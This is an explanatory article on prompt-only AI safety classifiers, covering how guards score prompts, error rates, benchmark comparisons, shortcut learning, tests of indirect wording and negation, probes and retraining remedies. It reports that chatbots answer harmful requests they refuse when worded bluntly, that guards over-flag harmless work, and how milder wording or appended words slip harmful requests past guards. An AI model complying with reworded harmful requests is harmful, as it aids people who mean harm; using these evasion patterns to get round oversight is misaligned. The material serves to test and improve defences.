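# Limits of prompt-only safety classifiers, and how to test and extend them

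## What a prompt-only safety classifier sees and decides

A safety classifier, or guard, is a program that labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use guards because the language model that writes the answers (the target model) sometimes complies with requests it should refuse. A guard can receive the user's message, the conversation before it, the answer, or all of these. A prompt-only guard receives only the user's current message. It labels that message before anyone sees a reply, so it is fast and takes little compute, but this also limits what it can get right.

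### From message to verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to buy a tiger in America, an example from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced one of the first guards built on a large language model. The application first copies the question to the guard, usually inside a fixed instruction that describes what counts as unsafe. The guard returns a score, say 0.07, and the application compares it with a threshold, above which it flags a text. Because 0.07 is below any sensible threshold, the application passes the question to the target model, which starts writing. If the score had been above the threshold, the application would have sent a refusal or passed the question to a more cautious model.

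The score itself is a simple quantity. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, give the formula for a guard from the French company Mistral AI. Shieldstral is a language model with 3 billion parameters that receives a piece of text and a yes/no question about it, such as whether the text promotes violence. Like any language model, it ends its reading with a number, called a logit, for every token (word or piece of a word) that could come next. The guard uses only the logits for "yes" and "no":

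s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits. Equal logits give a score of 0.5, and a lead of 2 for "yes" gives 0.88. Calvi and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5, but Mistral AI lets operators set their own, according to its August 2026 announcement, *Introducing Shieldstral*. An application with a threshold of 0.5 would block a message that scores 0.88, while one with a threshold of 0.9 would let it through. A claim about what a guard catches therefore means little unless it includes the threshold.

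Some systems start generating a response before the classifier has finished checking the prompt. Alibaba describes this workflow for the streaming version of the guard model in Qwen, its family of language models. The application sends the prompt to the guard and the target model at the same time, and halts the conversation if the guard flags the prompt. This shortens the user's wait, but the operator pays for a few unused tokens when a prompt is flagged.

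### How guards are built

The older design is a small encoder with a classification head. The encoder is a transformer that turns a whole text into a list of numbers, and the head is a thin layer of weights that converts those numbers into a score, often one for each category of harm. Inan and colleagues observed in 2023 that the moderation services then available, including Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, all ran on small conventional transformers. These models need little compute to run, but their categories are encoded in the head's weights, so adding a category requires more training.

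Llama Guard replaced the encoder with a 7-billion-parameter language model that answers in words. Its input has four parts: a list of harm categories with guidelines, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and a description of the output format. Because the guidelines are part of the input, an operator can edit them without retraining the model. The first token of the output is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that token is the score. If the token is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories that the text violates. To train the model, Inan and colleagues took opening messages from a public dataset of conversations, had a Llama model write both compliant and refusing replies, and asked an in-house red team (staff who attack a system to find its faults) to label messages and replies separately. The dataset had 13,997 examples, a quarter of which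 they kept for evaluation.

Most open guards that now lead the benchmarks derive from this second design, though the distinction between the two designs has become less clear. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard with a generative version that writes out its label and a streaming version that attaches classification heads to the last layer of a language model.

It is also possible to do without a second model. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, read the verdict off the target model's own internal activations. As the target model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a vector h for the last token. From labelled training prompts they compute the average vector μ of the safe class and of the unsafe class at each layer, and they measure how far a new prompt lies from each average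 by the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where the covariance matrix Σ corrects for directions in which prompts vary a lot anyway. Each layer yields a probability of harm, and a weighted sum over the informative layers gives the final score. The target model has to compute the vectors in any case, so the check adds less than 0.001% to the cost of reading the prompt. Across eight datasets the method averaged an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall, defined below) of 90.2 on the model OLMo2-7B, against 88.9 for WildGuard, the best separate guard in the comparison. On Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of similar size it stayed a little below WildGuard.

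### Prompt-only by design or by use

That last method cannot score a response, since it runs before there is one. Most guards can. Llama Guard accepts conversations of one or more turns, and changing the wording of its instruction switches it from judging the user to judging the assistant. *WildGuard* (2024) presents a single model that detects harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Qwen's sample code uses one guard for both tasks, passing it a list of one message to check a prompt and a list of two to check a reply. Shieldstral has a field for the document under review, which may be a prompt, a response or a pair.

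For these guards, "prompt-only" describes how the application uses the model. Anyone who inherits a system with a disappointing prompt filter should check what the application passes to the guard before looking for another model. A guard's published score on responses is not evidence of how well it classifies prompts, because the developers measured the two tasks separately and a guard can be good at one and mediocre at the other.

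### Why check the prompt alone

The most obvious reason to check only the prompt is that it saves money. The tiger question is about ten tokens long, while *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) reports about 3,100 tokens per full conversation on one benchmark of multi-turn attacks. A guard that rereads the history at every turn also processes the opening message again each time, unless the system caches its earlier work. When a prompt check stops a request, the operator also saves the cost of generating an answer and doesn't have to withdraw harmful text that is already partly on screen.

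*Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* (Chrabaszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper that preceded their work on prototypes, found that even plain language models may answer prompts that their own activations mark as unsafe. A simple classifier can detect these prompts from the final hidden state of the last token. Training the model harder to refuse tends to worsen its answers to ordinary requests, so the paper proposes using a light classifier to send only flagged prompts to a "safe" version of the model and the rest to the unaltered one.

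A false alarm does less harm under this arrangement, since the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal, but it still does some. The Decoder reports in *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* that the safety filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 diverted 8 to 9% of tasks to a weaker model, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A medical physicist called the product unusable because his work so often includes the word "nuclear".

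### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of harmful cases the guard flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Unlike the other two, precision depends on how common harmful cases are, and in most products they are rare.

Take 100,000 messages of which 1% are harmful, and a guard with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate:

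| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |

Precision is 900 out of 1,890, or 48%. More than half of the messages this guard stops are harmless, even though it stops only 1% of all harmless messages. If harmful messages made up 0.1% of the traffic, precision would drop to 8%. To reach 90% precision at the original rate of harm, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%. The usual way to do that is to raise the threshold, which also lets more harmful messages through.

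Published comparisons mostly report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (2PR / (P + R)). Like precision, F1 depends on how common harmful messages are. The guard in the table has an F1 of 62%. With the same recall and false positive rate, it would have an F1 of 94% on a test set in which half the messages are harmful.

Two other measures don't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so random guessing gets 0.5 whatever the share of harmful cases. AUPRC is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing gets an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful cases, so 0.5 is no better than chance on a balanced test set but very good on traffic that is 1% harmful.

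### Identical inputs, identical verdicts

These measures count errors regardless of cause, and training cannot remove one of the causes. Kim writes a guard as a function of the whole conversation, y = G(u₁, a₁, …, uₙ, aₙ), where each u is a user message and each a is an answer. A prompt-only guard is a function of the last user message alone, y = G(uₙ), so it always gives the same verdict for the same message. If two users send the same words but the right verdicts differ, the guard gets one of them wrong.

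If flagging a particular message would be right on a share p of the occasions when users send it, a guard errs with frequency p if it always lets the message through and 1 − p if it always flags it. The smaller of these two numbers is the lowest error rate any prompt-only guard can achieve on that message. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the resulting error rate is an average of the two. When p is 2%, always letting the message through produces the fewest errors, but it misses every harmful occasion.

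The right verdict can depend on the target model's reply, which a prompt-only guard never receives. Inan and colleagues pair the tiger question with a reply that recommends stealing a tiger from a zoo, and they label the question safe and the reply unsafe. Another reply might have explained the permit rules. The prompt label, which records whether the message asks for something harmful, is "safe" in both cases, and a prompt-only guard can get it right. The interaction label, which records whether the target model's response is harmful, differs between the two cases, so a guard that sees only the question cannot determine it.

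A prompt-only classifier also lacks the earlier turns, the user's identity and the nature of the product. Calvi and colleagues write that most existing guards give "identical labels regardless of who is asking or why", even though text suitable for a cybersecurity research tool could do serious harm on a mental health platform. They propose adding the operator's policy to the guard's input, which lets the guard treat the two platforms differently. The guard still can't distinguish between two users of the same product unless the operator also supplies reliable information about each user.

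Misreading is a separate failure, in which the guard does not use evidence that is in its input. For example, a message contains a "not", or states its purpose in the second sentence, and the guard scores it as if those words were absent. A better guard could get such a case right from the same text. Mistral AI's model card for *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* lists encoded or transliterated text, very long documents and underrepresented languages among the conditions that reduce reliability, and in each of these the guard has received the content.

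Whether a guard misread its input or lacked information determines which fix is worth paying for. More training data, a larger model or a different threshold may fix misreading, but missing information calls for a wider input. To tell the two apart, a tester can show annotators only the text the guard received and ask for a verdict. If they agree on the right answer, the guard misread the text. If they disagree or ask who the user is, the text probably does not contain enough information to decide. If another guard classifies the same inputs correctly under the same policy, that also suggests misreading.

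Whether a message counts as unsafe can depend on the policy in force. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy, and an operator can count such cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a set of messages from real users of a chatbot, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Nvidia's Aegis dataset, strict mode does better, with 91.4 against 76.0. The guard assigns the same labels in both modes, but the boundary between safe and unsafe differs between the two datasets, so a guard that can't tell which policy applies will do poorly on one of them.

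### How current guards score

Mistral AI's comparison, published with Shieldstral in August 2026, covers most of the open guards now in use. These are its F1 scores for English prompts. The last column is the unweighted mean of the other five.

| Guard | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat | Aegis v2 | HarmBench | OpenAI Moderation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral (3B) | 88.1 | 84.1 | 86.2 | 99.4 | 81.4 | 87.8 |
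| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | 87.3 | 79.8 | 84.4 | 94.5 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.2 | 75.6 | 84.6 | 99.3 | 74.7 | 84.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (4B) | 84.4 | 72.2 | 86.3 | 96.1 | 74.7 | 82.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 74.3 | 51.0 | 71.5 | 97.9 | 73.9 | 73.7 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 46.0 | 62.4 | 65.8 | 50.2 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

Mistral's publicity instead leads with an average over prompts, responses and multilingual sets. Shieldstral and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard tie on that average at 84.9, and Qwen3Guard scores 84.0. GPT-OSS-Safeguard writes out its reasoning before each verdict, so it takes far more compute to run than a guard that stops after one token.

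The smallest guard in the table has the highest mean score, so size explains little here. Four of the six guards score almost perfectly on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Scores on ToxicChat differ by more than thirty points, and the Qwen results suggest that part of this gap comes from disagreement over borderline messages.

Mistral tested its own product against its rivals, and some of the results depend on the tester's choices. Llama Guard 4 gets similar results on the WildGuard test set in two comparisons, 74.3 in Mistral's and 73.0 in the Qwen Team's. ShieldGemma's results vary more, from 46.0 in Mistral's comparison to 54.2 in the Qwen Team's and 58.9 in that of Chrabąszcz and colleagues. Llama Guard 4 returns a label and ShieldGemma returns a score, so the most likely reasons for the variation are the threshold applied to that score and the wording of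 the policy. Mistral used a threshold of 0.5, which may not be the best one for ShieldGemma.

An F1 score in the eighties on a benchmark also doesn't carry over directly to live traffic. A guard with 85% precision and 85% recall on a balanced test set has a false positive rate of 15%. Applied without adjustment to the 100,000 messages above, that rate would produce 14,850 false alarms for 850 harmful messages caught. The rate on real traffic is lower, because benchmarks deliberately include harmless messages that resemble harmful ones, and most everyday messages don't. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that their classifier flags about 1% of benign prompts. An operator still has to measure the rate on the product's own traffic instead of relying on either figure.

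A safety classifier's score on one benchmark may not carry over to another, as Mistral found while developing Shieldstral. Before the team added synthetic training data, a version trained on public datasets reached an F1 of 88.5 on validation data from Aegis v2. The team then tested it on a set with finer categories of harm, written independently of the training labels, where it had to distinguish between neighbouring categories. F1 fell to 61.1. Precision was still 90.8%, but recall was 46.0%, so the classifier missed more than half of the violations.

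## Testing whether the classifier follows wording or intent

In a classifier's training data, examples labelled unsafe tend to contain more alarming words than those labelled safe. The classifier can then score well by detecting these words and ignoring the rest of the message, which researchers call shortcut learning. A high benchmark score doesn't rule this out, because a test set from the same source as the training data usually contains the same pattern. The shortcut fails when someone makes a harmful request in mild words or a harmless one in alarming words.

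### How words come to stand for harm

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, measured the pattern in the training data of WildGuard. For each word w and label y they computed the local mutual information,

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y | w) / p(y)).

Suppose half of all training prompts are unsafe. If a word appears in 10% of prompts, and 80% of those prompts are unsafe, its LMI with the unsafe label is 0.08 × log(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.04. A word that appears equally often under both labels has an LMI of zero.

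The five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can", none of which has anything to do with safety. The safe examples were mostly questions and the harmful ones mostly commands, a pattern that easily arises when a language model writes the training data.

To test whether guards rely on these words, Tasawong and colleagues built strings of words drawn at random from the 100 most closely tied to the harmful label. The strings contained no request, yet WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard generally flagged more of them as the number of such words grew. The team also appended words tied to the safe label to 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard missed 135 of the altered prompts, compared with the roughly 40 misses implied by its recall on the originals. WildGuard missed only 20 (about 3%).

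The mix of words also helps explain why a guard's precision varies between benchmarks. Words tied to the harmful label make up 16.5% of the average safe prompt in WildGuard's training data. The share is 29.8% for safe prompts in OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where WildGuard's precision was 39.9%. It is 13.2% for safe prompts in XSTest, where precision was 98.4%. This comparison is only suggestive, because precision also depends on how many harmful prompts each benchmark contains.

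### Two tests at one threshold

Wording and intent usually change together, so a tester has to change one and hold the other fixed. For one set of test prompts, the tester rewords a harmful request without changing what it asks for, so the right verdict is "unsafe" for every version. For another set, the tester rewrites a harmful prompt to have a harmless purpose, keeping the topic, grammar and vocabulary as close to the original as possible, so the right verdict changes to "safe".

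| | Guard that follows intent | Guard that follows wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same harmful aim, milder wording | Flags every version | Flags fewer as the wording gets milder |
| Similar wording, harmless aim | Flags only the harmful version | Flags both versions |

A tester needs both the reworded harmful requests and the harmless versions, because a classifier that flags every message gets a perfect score on the first set and fails only on the second.

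The tester should set the threshold using ordinary traffic and keep it the same throughout, because a live guard applies one threshold to all messages, whether blunt or mild. Picking a new threshold for each version of the prompts would hide the drop in scores that the test is meant to detect.

### The same aim at three levels of explicitness

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, applied the first of these tests to 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request had three versions that differed in explicitness, or how plainly they stated its aim. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it in neutral terms, and the blunt version spells it out. The original request served as the version at its own level, and a language model wrote the other two.

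Two language models checked whether the rewriting had preserved the aim, and two people checked a sample of 100 sets. The people judged the aim unchanged in 97% and 100% of the sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one, so the contrast between indirect and plain wording is better established than that between direct and blunt.

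Karne set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. These are the shares of the 647 requests that each guard flagged:

| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (120B) | 59% | 74% | 76% |

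Much of this drop doesn't show up in AUROC. WildGuard misses 46% of the indirect requests, yet its AUROC on them is 0.96, which means it nearly always scores them above ordinary messages. Most ordinary messages score very low, so an indirect request can score higher than almost all of them and still fall below the threshold.

The indirect versions are also the longest, with a median of 46 tokens, compared with 32 for the blunt versions and 20 for the direct ones. Length alone can't explain the results, because the direct versions are the shortest but their flag rate falls between the other two.

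A guard may be right to give mild wording a lower score, since a novelist or a researcher might send the same indirect text as someone who means harm. In Karne's study, two automated graders compared the target model's answers with the original request. For 86% of the requests that got through only in milder wording, both graders rated at least one answer harmful. That is a good reason to stop such an exchange, whoever sent the message, but it doesn't show that most people who write this way intend harm.

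### Recall on the requests that the target model answers

Karne sent every version to Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It complied most often with the indirect wording, which is also the wording that guards are worst at catching.

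The number of harmful requests that get past the guard and receive an answer is

A × (1 − R),

where A is the number of requests that the target model answers and R is the guard's recall on those requests. Recall on the requests that the target model refuses does not enter the formula. Blocking one of those prevents no harm, because the user would not have received harmful help anyway. Llama Guard 3 flags about 600 of the blunt requests, an impressive figure on a benchmark, and only 6 of them are requests that Gemma would have answered.

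For the indirect requests, the results are:

| Guard | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 63% | 55% |

Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more mildly. When the wording was mild enough for Gemma to answer, Llama Guard 3 let 321 of these requests through, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the best of the four classifiers, let 153 through.

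The paper's title describes some guards better than others. GPT-OSS-Safeguard catches 78% of the direct requests that were refused and 39% of those that were answered, but on indirect requests the gap is small enough to be chance. Its scores also cluster so close to 1 that 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed from run to run, so Karne had to take the majority verdict of three runs.

The answered and refused requests at a given level are different requests, and the target model might be answering the less serious ones. Karne checked this by dividing the requests into eight categories of harm. With the four guards pooled, recall in every category was between 1.13 and 1.88 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones. Severity could still vary within a category. The comparison across levels avoids this problem because it uses the same requests at every level.

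A guard's recall on answered requests depends on the target model. When Karne replaced Gemma with Qwen3-32B, the number of indirect requests answered rose from 340 to 482. The best guard missed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen refused in blunt wording but answered in milder wording. An operator therefore has to repeat the measurement after changing the target model. For 647 requests at one level, this requires generating and judging 5,176 answers.

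### Lower thresholds and stacked guards

Lowering the threshold catches more of these requests but also flags many harmless ones. Cutting WildGuard's misses from 177 to 39 of the 344 requests requires a 10% false positive rate, and Llama Guard 3 still misses 272 at that rate.

The choice of harmless messages used to set the thresholds matters almost as much. The thresholds that flag 1% of WildChat flag 2.0 to 3.6% of messages from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. When Karne reset the thresholds to flag 1% of that collection, WildGuard's misses rose from 177 to 258 and Qwen3Guard's from 245 to 330. A 1% false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which messages were used to measure it.

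Operators often run several guards and block a message if any of them flags it. If WildGuard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard each keep their own threshold, the pair misses 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone. But the pair also flags 1.8% of harmless messages, because each guard adds false alarms. When GPT-OSS-Safeguard runs alone with its threshold lowered until it also flags 1.8% of harmless messages, it misses 116 requests.

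Keeping the pair at 1% requires raising both thresholds, and the pair then misses 163 requests. No pair in the study beat the best single monitor under this rule. A stack of all seven monitors Karne tested, including three that use the target model's activations, missed 184. Averaging two monitors' scores, instead of blocking when either flags a request, helped in one of the 21 pairs, where it cut misses from 153 to 133. Stacking works best when monitors miss different requests, but in 15 of the 21 pairs the two monitors missed the same requests more often than independent errors would predict.

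### Changing the activations and leaving the text alone

Karne also tested explicitness inside Qwen3Guard. For half of the requests, Karne subtracted the guard's activations for the indirect version from those for the blunt version and averaged the differences:

e = average of [h(blunt) − h(indirect)].

This gives a direction in the guard's activations that corresponds to blunter wording. Karne added it to the activations for the other half, using only indirect requests that Gemma answers, without changing the text. Adding a fifth of the average difference raised the flag rate from 26% to 57%. Adding half of it raised the rate to 91%, and adding all of it raised the rate to 100%. Adding random directions of the same size left the rate between 26% and 28%.

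A direction computed only from harmless requests, rewritten at the same three levels, raised the flag rate to 96%, so the guard's verdict depends partly on bluntness itself. Bluntness or alarming words alone don't determine the verdict, since Qwen3Guard flags only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts at the same threshold, even though they contain words such as "kill" in innocent uses. Karne tried the intervention on one guard and calls its result consistent with the other results, not proof of them.

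### Probes and harmless twins

A probe is a small classifier that uses the target model's own activations, like the one that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on the final hidden state. Probes can still miss many indirect requests, although they might be expected to depend less on wording because the target model has already processed the meaning. In Karne's tests, two probes and a similar method called Latent Guard caught 66 to 71% of the indirect requests that Gemma refuses and only 21 to 24% of those it answers. Gemma's internal signal of harm is weak for the requests it answers, which may explain why probes built on that signal miss them too.

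Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes on harmless counterparts of harmful prompts. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, and accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets exceeded 98%. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short sequences of words, reached 84 to 100%. The datasets were so easy to separate by vocabulary that the probes' high scores did not show whether they detected intent.

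The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8 to 37% of these new prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the new prompts so that they no longer followed the pattern of the harmful ones, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had learned the form of the request as well as its words.

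When the team asked the language models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models did far better than the probes, answering correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. The probes therefore missed a distinction that the models could draw. Wang and colleagues conclude that the fault is inherent to probing, because two other types of classifier did no better. But they trained those classifiers on similarly narrow data, with at most 500 prompts from each source, which makes shortcuts easy to learn. Some twins must also have read oddly, since the instructions asked for substitutes that sound like the original words. Karne's probes, trained on a more varied set of 3,000 prompts, separated indirect harmful requests from ordinary chat with an AUROC above 0.9.

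*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports a more drastic result. Removing the most predictive words reduced the AUROC of linear probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is far worse than chance and means the probes ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones more than nine times in ten. The remaining words were evidently associated with the wrong label. The paper also proposes training on harmful and harmless prompts that share vocabulary, but tests this only in a preliminary pilot.

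*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that monitor a text as it arrives and raise false alarms at isolated biological terms. It proposes training the probe to require evidence from several parts of the text before flagging harm.

### Subtracting the influence of keywords

An operator can try to correct a shortcut without retraining the guard. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and ran WildGuard on the result. They then subtracted a fraction of the shuffled prompt's score from the intact prompt's score.

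Correcting for words tied to harm raised average precision over six benchmarks from 69.2% to 73.9% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 89.1%. Correcting for words tied to safety raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%. Alarming words are real evidence of harm in many messages, and subtracting their effect discards that evidence too. The method also requires running the classifier twice as many times.

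### A harmless twin for every kind of harm

The more thorough remedy is to change the training data so that wording no longer predicts the label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes two guards built this way, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, both prompt-only by design. Their training pipeline divides harm into narrow subcategories and generates a harmless counterpart for each, keeping the same topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible. For arson, the counterpart concerns fire investigation, which also uses words such as "accelerant".

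The harmless purpose comes from a list of nine, including legal, historical, journalistic and clinical ones. If a word appears equally often under both labels, its LMI is zero and detecting it doesn't help the guard predict the label. The pipeline applies the same disguises, such as role-play or unusual formatting, to harmful and harmless prompts, so that the disguise doesn't predict the label either. It keeps each harmful prompt and its harmless twin on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the guard could do well on a test prompt by recognising the topic from training.

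The smaller HaloGuard averages an F1 of 90.9 over seven benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 4.3%. The best rival in Astroware's comparison, a guard almost nine times its size, averages an F1 of 87.0. The report gives two false positive rates for the larger HaloGuard, 3.5% and 4.7%. These results can't show how much the twins contributed, because the comparison doesn't include the same guard trained without them. The pipeline also took real phrasing from the training sets of WildGuard, Aegis and ToxicChat, whose test sets are among the seven benchmarks.

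Astroware's own review of errors suggests that twins reduce over-flagging but don't eliminate it. The team attributed 77% of the apparent misses it examined, but only 3% of the false alarms, to wrong benchmark labels.

### Training at every level of explicitness

Karne isolated the effect of the training data by fine-tuning the same guard, Qwen3Guard, on several mixtures. The training set drew on 450 of the 647 requests, and Karne used the other 197 for testing. Gemma answers 105 of the test requests in their indirect form. Karne reset each version's threshold so that it flagged 1% of WildChat messages.

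| Training data added | Recall on answered requests | False positives, indirect harmless prompts | False positives, XSTest | Recall on 24 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
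| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty term | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training the guard on rewrites of only the harmful requests gives the highest recall, 98%. Indirect wording then appears in the training data only under the label "unsafe", and the guard flags 16.1% of harmless prompts that are worded indirectly. Adding ordinary harmless prompts rewritten at the same three levels removes nearly all of these false positives and still leaves recall at 89%. The original guard reaches only 68% recall, even when its threshold allows 10% false positives.

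XSTest shows a cost that the harmless rewrites don't remove. False positives there are 9.4%, against 0.4% before fine-tuning. The guard had seen many alarming words in harmful requests and almost none in harmless ones. Karne's last mixture therefore adds harmless requests with alarming words, also at three levels, and changes the quantity that training minimises:

L = −log p(y | x) + w · KL(new verdict ‖ old verdict).

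The first term rewards the right label y for the prompt x. The second, weighted by w, applies only to harmless prompts and grows as the guard's label probabilities move away from those of the unmodified guard. False positives on XSTest fall to 4.8%, but recall on harmful requests framed as attempts at persuasion also falls, from 36% to 23%.

Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern, but with more false positives. Harmful rewrites alone raised its recall on answered requests from 5% to 99%, but its false positive rate on indirect harmless prompts reached 38%. With both harmful and harmless rewrites, recall was about 90%, but the model flagged 30% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The last mixture reduced that to 13%.

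Karne's rewrites are all single English messages written by a language model, and the held-back requests went through the same rewriting process as the training requests. The gain on the other benchmarks, from 44% to 55% with rewrites on both sides, is therefore a better guide to how the classifier handles unfamiliar wording than the jump from 24% to 89%.

### When hard negatives teach a new shortcut

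A common way to reduce false alarms is to train on hard negatives, harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 of them from OR-Bench. Using them alongside harmful requests in their original wording reduced recall on answered requests from 42% to 3.5%, well below the original guard's recall. False positives on XSTest fell only from 13.7% to 9.6%.

OR-Bench's harmless prompts tend to approach sensitive subjects indirectly, as do many attempts to persuade a model to help with something harmful. The guard's training data had included this style only with the label "safe". Adding the same prompts to the mixture with rewrites in both classes left recall on answered requests at 91%, because that mixture also contained indirect harmful requests. But recall on persuasion attempts, whose style the rewrites did not cover, fell from 36% to 3.5%.

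HaloGuard's twins are hard negatives too, and almost half of its training prompts are harmless but close to the boundary of a harmful category. The method is compatible in principle with Karne's result, because Karne added harmless prompts in a style that had no harmful counterpart, while HaloGuard generates harmless and harmful prompts together and applies the same disguises to both. Its smaller model also has an F1 of 95.9 on WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial prompts, so it shows no sign of the collapse that Karne saw.

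A guard trained on HaloGuard's pairs could learn to rely on any style that is more common among the harmful or the harmless prompts. The harmless prompts have a legal, historical or clinical purpose, so the guard could learn to treat those purposes as a sign of safety unless enough harmful prompts claim them too. HaloGuard's pipeline adds harmful prompts with educational and research pretexts, which should help. But it doesn't match harmful and harmless prompts for explicitness, and HaloGuard's benchmark scores don't separate indirect requests from blunt ones. Testing the guard on Karne's 647 requests would show how explicitness affects its results on harmful prompts. Rewriting HaloGuard's harmless prompts at the same three levels would allow the same test on harmless ones.

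## Testing negation

A harmful question and a harmless one can differ by a single word. "How do I make toxic gas from household cleaners?" is a request for help with something dangerous, while "How do I avoid making toxic gas from household cleaners?" is a request for safety advice. A guard that relies on alarming words is likely to flag both. But negation doesn't always make a message harmless, so a guard that lowers its score whenever "not" appears will let harmful requests through.

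### What the negation applies to

In linguistics, the scope of a negation is the part of the sentence it affects. In the question about avoiding toxic gas, the scope includes the harmful act, so the negation reverses the request. When someone writes that no Muslim deserves to die, the scope includes the hateful claim, which the writer rejects. Quoting an insult to report it has a similar effect, even if the sentence has no "not", because the writer isn't making the insult.

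The negation in a disclaimer, such as a promise not to hurt anyone, applies only to the writer's intentions. The target model could still fully answer any harmful request in the same message.

| Use of negation | What it applies to | Right verdict | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention question | The harmful act | Safe | The guard flags a request for safety advice |
| Rejection or report of a harmful statement | The statement | Safe | The guard flags the person who objects to it |
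| Disclaimer | The writer's intentions | Same as without the disclaimer | The guard lets a harmful request through |

Negation can also make a message harmful. A question about passing a background check is usually innocent, but one about avoiding the check may not be, because the negation applies to a safeguard. A tester who is unsure what a negation applies to can consider what a helpful answer would contain. If that answer would include instructions for causing harm, the message is a harmful request, even if it is phrased as a safety question.

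One guard can make both kinds of error. Suppose a simple classifier adds up a fixed weight for each word and flags a message if the total is above zero. If the alarming words in a request add up to +3, the classifier must give "not" a weight of −3 or lower to let the matching prevention question through. But "not" has the same weight in a disclaimer, where it cancels the alarming words even though the request hasn't changed. No single weight gives the right verdict on both messages, so the classifier has to account for which words the negation applies to.

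### How language models process a "not"

Transformers can handle negation in principle, because their attention layers combine information from different words. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and its positive counterpart. For each pair, they compared the logits of two candidate answers, one right for each prompt. The models gave the right answer the higher logit for 92 to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones. Guessing would give 50%.

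Yet in 95 to 98% of pairs, the negation shifted the model's preference in the right direction, though often by too little to change the answer. Suppose the logit for "bird" is higher than the logit for the right answer by 4 without the negation and by 1 with it. The model still answers "bird". In a guard that compares the logits for "yes" and "no", leads of 4 and 1 for "yes" would give scores of 0.98 and 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the message with or without the negation.

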